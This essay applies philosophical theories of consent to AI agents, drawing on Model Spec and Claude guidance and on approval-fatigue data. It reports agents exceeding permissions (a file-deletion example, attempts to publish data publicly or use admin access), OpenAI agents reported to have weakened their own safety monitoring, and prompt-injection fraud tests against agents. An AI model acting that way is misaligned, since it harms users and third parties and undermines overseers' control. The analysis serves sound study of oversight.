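### An expression standard with a veto

As a theory of consent, this rule treats expression as enough unless other evidence defeats it, much like the communication clause in Bolinger's disjunctive account. It is not a hybrid, because it lets an agent act on an insincere instruction if nothing in the records shows the user's objection.

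The veto still makes most sense to someone who thinks willingness matters. Suppose a user writes to a friend that she does not accept the deletion of a report and will give the instruction only to look cooperative in a meeting. Right afterwards, she tells an agent to delete the report. A minimal hybrid theorist will say that she has given permission, while a full hybrid theorist will treat her message to the friend as a reason to stop.

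Such cases are probably rare. More often, the records will suggest that a user misunderstood a question or meant something narrower, in which case she has not consented on either hybrid theory. So the choice between the two theories should make little difference to how an agent behaves.

OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, seem to follow a similar design. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give a dot goals and define what it can do on its own, and a separate check takes place before it acts.

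The worse a wrongful go-ahead is compared with a needless block, the weaker the sign of unwillingness that should stop an agent. Suppose again that a wrongful go-ahead is *c* times as bad as a needless block, and let *p* be the probability that the person is unwilling. Going ahead has an expected loss of *pc* and stopping has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so going ahead is better if *p* is below 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally bad, the agent may act whenever the person is more likely than not to be willing. If a wrongful go-ahead is 99 times as bad, the agent may act only if the chance of unwillingness is below 1%.

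An agent can usually also ask. Suppose that asking always brings a true answer and is *a* times as bad as a needless block. Asking is then the best option when *a* is smaller than both *pc* and 1 − *p*. If *a* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.5, the agent should ask only if there is more than a 10% chance that the person is unwilling. If *c* is 99 instead, it should ask once that chance exceeds about one in 2,000. This is a strong case for asking before acts that could do serious harm, but it assumes that people's answers reveal what they accept.

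### The shared folder

Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a folder she shares with a colleague. The folder contains forty of the colleague's drafts, which nobody has opened for two years. The agent could move them to an archive that anyone can restore them from, or delete them permanently.

A user who tells an agent to "tidy" has given permission for something, but the word does not clearly cover deletion. OpenAI (2025) used a similar example in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. In that example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The user spoke intentionally and was willing for the assistant to do what she had in mind, but she did not consent to the deletion because it was not the act she permitted.

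Agents do make mistakes of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several from the company's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked both actions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

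Now suppose the user confirms that she wants the drafts deleted, but they belong to her colleague. The agent needs his permission too. He has never mentioned the drafts, but he has ignored them for two years, which suggests that he would not mind losing them. The folder also contains one of his reports from the previous year. Last month he told the team to delete any of his reports from that year, but he edited this one yesterday. The table shows what the agent would do if it considered only his permission.

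| Standard | The drafts he never mentioned | The report he edited yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Expression only | Leaves them alone | Removes it |
| Inferred willingness only | Removes them | Leaves it alone |
| Both | Leaves them alone | Leaves it alone |
| Either | Removes them | Removes it |

None of the four standards distinguishes archiving from permanent deletion, but which standard the agent should use depends partly on that distinction. If the agent only archives files, the worst likely result of accepting either kind of evidence is that the colleague has to restore his report. Requiring both would mean asking him about forty drafts he has probably forgotten. Accepting either seems reasonable for archiving, although the agent should still leave the report alone, because yesterday's edit is a clear sign that he is using it.

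If the agent deletes files permanently, either of the weaker standards can cause irreversible loss. An agent that relies only on his message destroys yesterday's work, while one that relies only on inference may destroy drafts he was keeping for a reason not recorded in any log, such as a dispute over who had an idea first. Requiring both prevents these losses, but the folder stays cluttered until someone messages him.

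Whether an act can be reversed depends partly on what people know. If the software keeps deleted files for thirty days, the colleague can recover his drafts only if he finds out in time. The agent could tell him what it has removed to give him a chance to object, but on either hybrid theory his silence would not be consent. Some acts that destroy nothing are also hard to undo. OpenAI mentions both sending an email and deleting a file as actions that call for extra care.

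### Whose consent is needed

The user's authority over the agent does not extend to her colleague's files. In the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions that its models should follow, with its own rules first, then instructions from developers, who build applications with the models, and then instructions from users. This ranking determines whom the model should obey when instructions conflict, not who can release whom from a duty. A developer outranks a user but cannot waive the colleague's claim to his drafts either.

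The agent may need consent from someone other than the colleague who wrote the drafts. If the drafts belong to their employer, a manager might be entitled to have them deleted without the colleague's consent. The agent then needs evidence of the manager's permission, though it may still be sensible to ask the colleague, who knows what the drafts are for.

Access settings alone do not establish whether the colleague consented to deletion. When he shared the folder, he may have given the user the technical ability to delete anything in it. He shared it on purpose, so a hybrid theorist can treat the sharing as an expression of permission for joint work, which might include moving files. It is much harder to treat it as permission to permanently delete his work.

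Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* gives the example of an engineer who lets Claude Code act without prompting him whenever he writes code, but reviews each action when it comments on another team's work on his behalf. This is a sensible precaution, since his colleagues may notice problems that he would not. But his review adds only his own approval, so if an action needs the other team's consent, he still has to get it from them.

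The colleague might instead give his permission to the user, who tells the agent that he does not mind. If she is telling the truth, he has expressed his willingness, and both hybrid theories can count this as consent to the deletion. But the agent has only her report, which seems enough for archiving the drafts. Before deleting them permanently, the agent could message the colleague in case she misheard him or he was talking about other files.

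### Approval without attention

So far, an approval has counted as good evidence that a person accepts what the agent is about to do. This is doubtful if people approve requests without reading them. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

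Anthropic found that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. To test how people respond to dangerous commands, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

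An approval is informative only if people tend to withhold it when they should. Users approve 97% of prompts, and the testers approved about 86% of the dangerous ones. If both rates held for the same people, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was acceptable by only 0.97/0.86, or about 1.1. After fifty prompts, the factor would be about 1.02. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different groups, but it suggests that an approval click in a long series of prompts provides almost no evidence of willingness.

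The experiment also tested auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they blocked six commands that the classifier allowed. These figures show what would have happened if Anthropic had combined the classifier with user approval.

| What a command needs to go ahead | Dangerous commands allowed, out of 1,053 |
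|---|---|
| The tester's approval | 910 |
| The classifier's approval | 116 |
| Both | 110 |
| Either | 916 |

Adding the tester's approval to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands, mainly because the testers approved nearly everything. If the two had made errors independently, the combined rule would have allowed about 100 commands, so their errors overlapped slightly more than chance would predict. The table also covers only dangerous commands, so it cannot show how often each rule would needlessly block a safe one.

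The comparison has other limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the study to support making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The classifier checks mainly for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A developer may knowingly want to run such a command, so the danger of a command does not show that it is unwanted.

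Anthropic's data from real use relates more directly to what users wanted. The company used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, rating how harmful the actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so they or their tasks may have differed in other ways, but the figures suggest that manual approval often fails to prevent actions users didn't ask for.

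On a full hybrid theory, a tester who approves a command without reading it has not consented to that command, because she has made no decision about it. The verdict is less clear on a minimal hybrid theory. She pressed the button on purpose and knew that doing so gave permission, so she may have meant to permit whatever the prompt contained. Unlike someone who signs a form in a language they cannot read, she could have read the command and chose not to. A minimal hybrid theorist could say either that she consented or that she lacked the knowledge valid consent requires.

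People also give agents permissions in advance. Nearly half of active users who run Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allow any command, and another 43% allow a whole programming language, such as Python. Anthropic considers the two equivalent in practice because a Python program can do almost anything. Many of these users probably wanted fewer interruptions and did not mean to permit every action.

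In auto mode, the system sets aside rules as broad as these and checks each command anyway. In doing so, it vetoes a real and deliberate expression. This resembles the objection Ferzan considered to the marital exemption, that an agreement with no limits is too broad to be valid.

A better-designed question may get a more considered answer. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. Perhaps they read plans more carefully than commands, or plans contain more that people disagree with. Either way, approval is better evidence of what users accept when they often withhold it. This favours asking a few substantial questions over asking for permission at every step. Asking the same person whether they are sure would add little, because they could easily click through the second message out of the same habit.

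### OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This gives inferred wishes an important role, but OpenAI limits that role in several ways.

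KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, reports that models should distinguish what a user has said from what they have inferred. A preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. Models should also not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. For example, an agent once told to delete old drafts should not conclude that the user always wants old drafts deleted.

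A passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, bears even more directly on the debate about consent. If a model predicts that a user would change their mind on reflection, it can raise the relevant considerations but should not treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". Renzo made a similar point about the neighbour's porch in the hurricane.

OpenAI lets models act on inference alone when little is at stake. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, context can override the defaults called "guidelines" without an explicit request. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits some swearing. Other defaults change only if a user or developer explicitly says so, and nobody can override the most basic rules. Mowshowitz says this ranking is fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

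The standard is therefore stricter for some defaults than for others. Either an expression or good evidence of what the user wants is enough for guidelines, but stronger defaults require an expression. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives an example of a stronger default. Users can explicitly ask for an argument from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear.

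OpenAI wants models to state their assumptions or ask when an action is unclear, sensitive or costly. Mowshowitz adds that a model should check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection. This goes further than looking for signs of unwillingness. Someone who asks a model to send an angry email may be fully willing now and regret it tomorrow. She consents on every view discussed here, so the model should check because she may be making a mistake.

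Mowshowitz is unhappy that OpenAI has changed the control of side effects from a rule that nobody could override into a default that users can explicitly set aside. The change is reasonable if the side effects fall on the user, who can accept risks to her own files, but harder to justify if they fall on her colleague, because she cannot accept those risks for him. OpenAI's separate principle of minimising harm may still protect him, and Mowshowitz mentions that, according to an AI model he consulted, the change made no practical difference.

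Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz says it emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI relies more on principles and rules of action. On instructions, the two companies want much the same thing. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goals behind them without assuming too much about what people really want. It also says that stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

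The constitution is more specific about approvals relayed by another AI agent. If that agent lacked the authority to give the approval itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval. Claude should also check approvals of harmful or irrevocable actions against whatever other information it has. On a hybrid theory, treating the message as a report is right because reporting that a person expressed consent cannot create that expression if it never took place.

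OpenAI reaches a similar result by a more general rule. In the 2025 version, text that a model finds in a document, a web page or another program's output has no authority by default. Suppose the agent tidying the folder finds a note from the colleague that reads "please delete my drafts". The agent need not obey the note, but the note may still express the missing permission. The agent should therefore treat it as evidence of consent and, because it could be forged, confirm that the colleague wrote it before permanently deleting the drafts.

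A veto also works only if the agent can still access the sign of unwillingness. OpenAI warns that long ChatGPT conversations can exceed what the model can process, so the software drops part of the history, and users may not know which part. A user who says early on that nobody should touch her colleague's files could reasonably think her refusal still applies, even after the software drops that message. Refusals are safer as settings that apply for the whole session. Claude Code lets organisations add rules that block an action even if a user later requests it.

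These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so an agent's designers cannot rely on the written rules alone.

### Consent given through an agent

Agents sometimes give consent as well as receive it. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy her a train ticket for less than £100. The agent finds one for £80, ticks a box to accept the terms and pays. The railway company receives an ordinary acceptance, but the agent supplied it, and the only willingness involved is the user's.

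The purchase itself is a fairly easy case for a hybrid theorist. The user accepted an act of this kind and intentionally said so to the agent, which passed her decision on to the company. She did not choose this particular ticket, but people can consent to one of several acts and leave the choice to someone else. If the agent buys a ticket for £180 instead, she has neither accepted the purchase nor expressed permission for it, so she has not consented on either hybrid theory.

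The company cannot tell the two purchases apart, because both end with the same click. When a human employee exceeds their authority, courts can already hold the employer to the deal if the employer's own conduct gave the other side good reason to think the employee was authorised. A similar rule for software would protect the company much as apparent consent protects a surgeon in tort law. A hybrid theorist could accept such a rule as a fair way of dividing losses and still deny that the user consented.

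The terms are a harder case because the user has not read them. She presumably accepts that tickets come with the usual conditions, such as a charge for changing the date. Westen would call this constructive consent. Many people who buy their own tickets do not read the terms either, so the agent did not create this problem. But someone who ticks the box herself at least knows there are terms and has a chance to look at them.

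Suppose the company also asks for permission to share her travel history with advertisers, and the agent agrees in order to finish the form, without her knowing about the question. She has not consented on either hybrid theory, because she neither accepted the sharing nor intended anyone to take her instruction as permission for it. The same seems true under EU law, which requires an indication of the person's own wishes. As with a pre-ticked box, no one can tell from the agent's click whether she noticed the question.

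The agent might instead have evidence that she always agrees to such requests. It could then be fairly confident that she would not object, but this would still be a prediction. She could avoid the problem by telling the agent in advance to accept or reject all requests for data sharing, which would be an intentional and fairly specific expression. An instruction to do whatever is necessary to complete a purchase would be much weaker evidence that she accepts data sharing.

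Standing permissions need limits for the same reason. KIberblick reports an example from the new Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks the user first if the bank details on a bill have changed. The user has agreed to pay her electricity supplier, but a bill with new details may come from someone else. The agent should ask because it is no longer clear whether this payment is the act she permitted, even though her permission has not expired and nothing suggests that she is now unwilling to pay for electricity.

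People can also plant false permissions for an agent to find. A web page might contain hidden text, written to look like part of the user's request, that tells the agent to send money to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it appears to express the user's consent to a payment the user never decided to make. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test such attacks, including attempts at financial fraud. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode in July 2026. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode, 5.83% succeeded, though OpenAI later released a new version of that mode.

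The user can reasonably bear the cost of some of her agent's mistakes, because she chose to use it and could have set a lower spending limit. This extends Renzo's idea of forfeiture to someone who has not deliberately misled anyone, and the extension is more plausible when the agent misreads an ambiguous instruction than when a criminal deceives it. Companies that accept purchases from agents could reduce both problems by asking for a record of what the user authorised, including the price limit and any terms she saw. The record would show how much of the agent's acceptance came from her, though it would not prove that she was willing.
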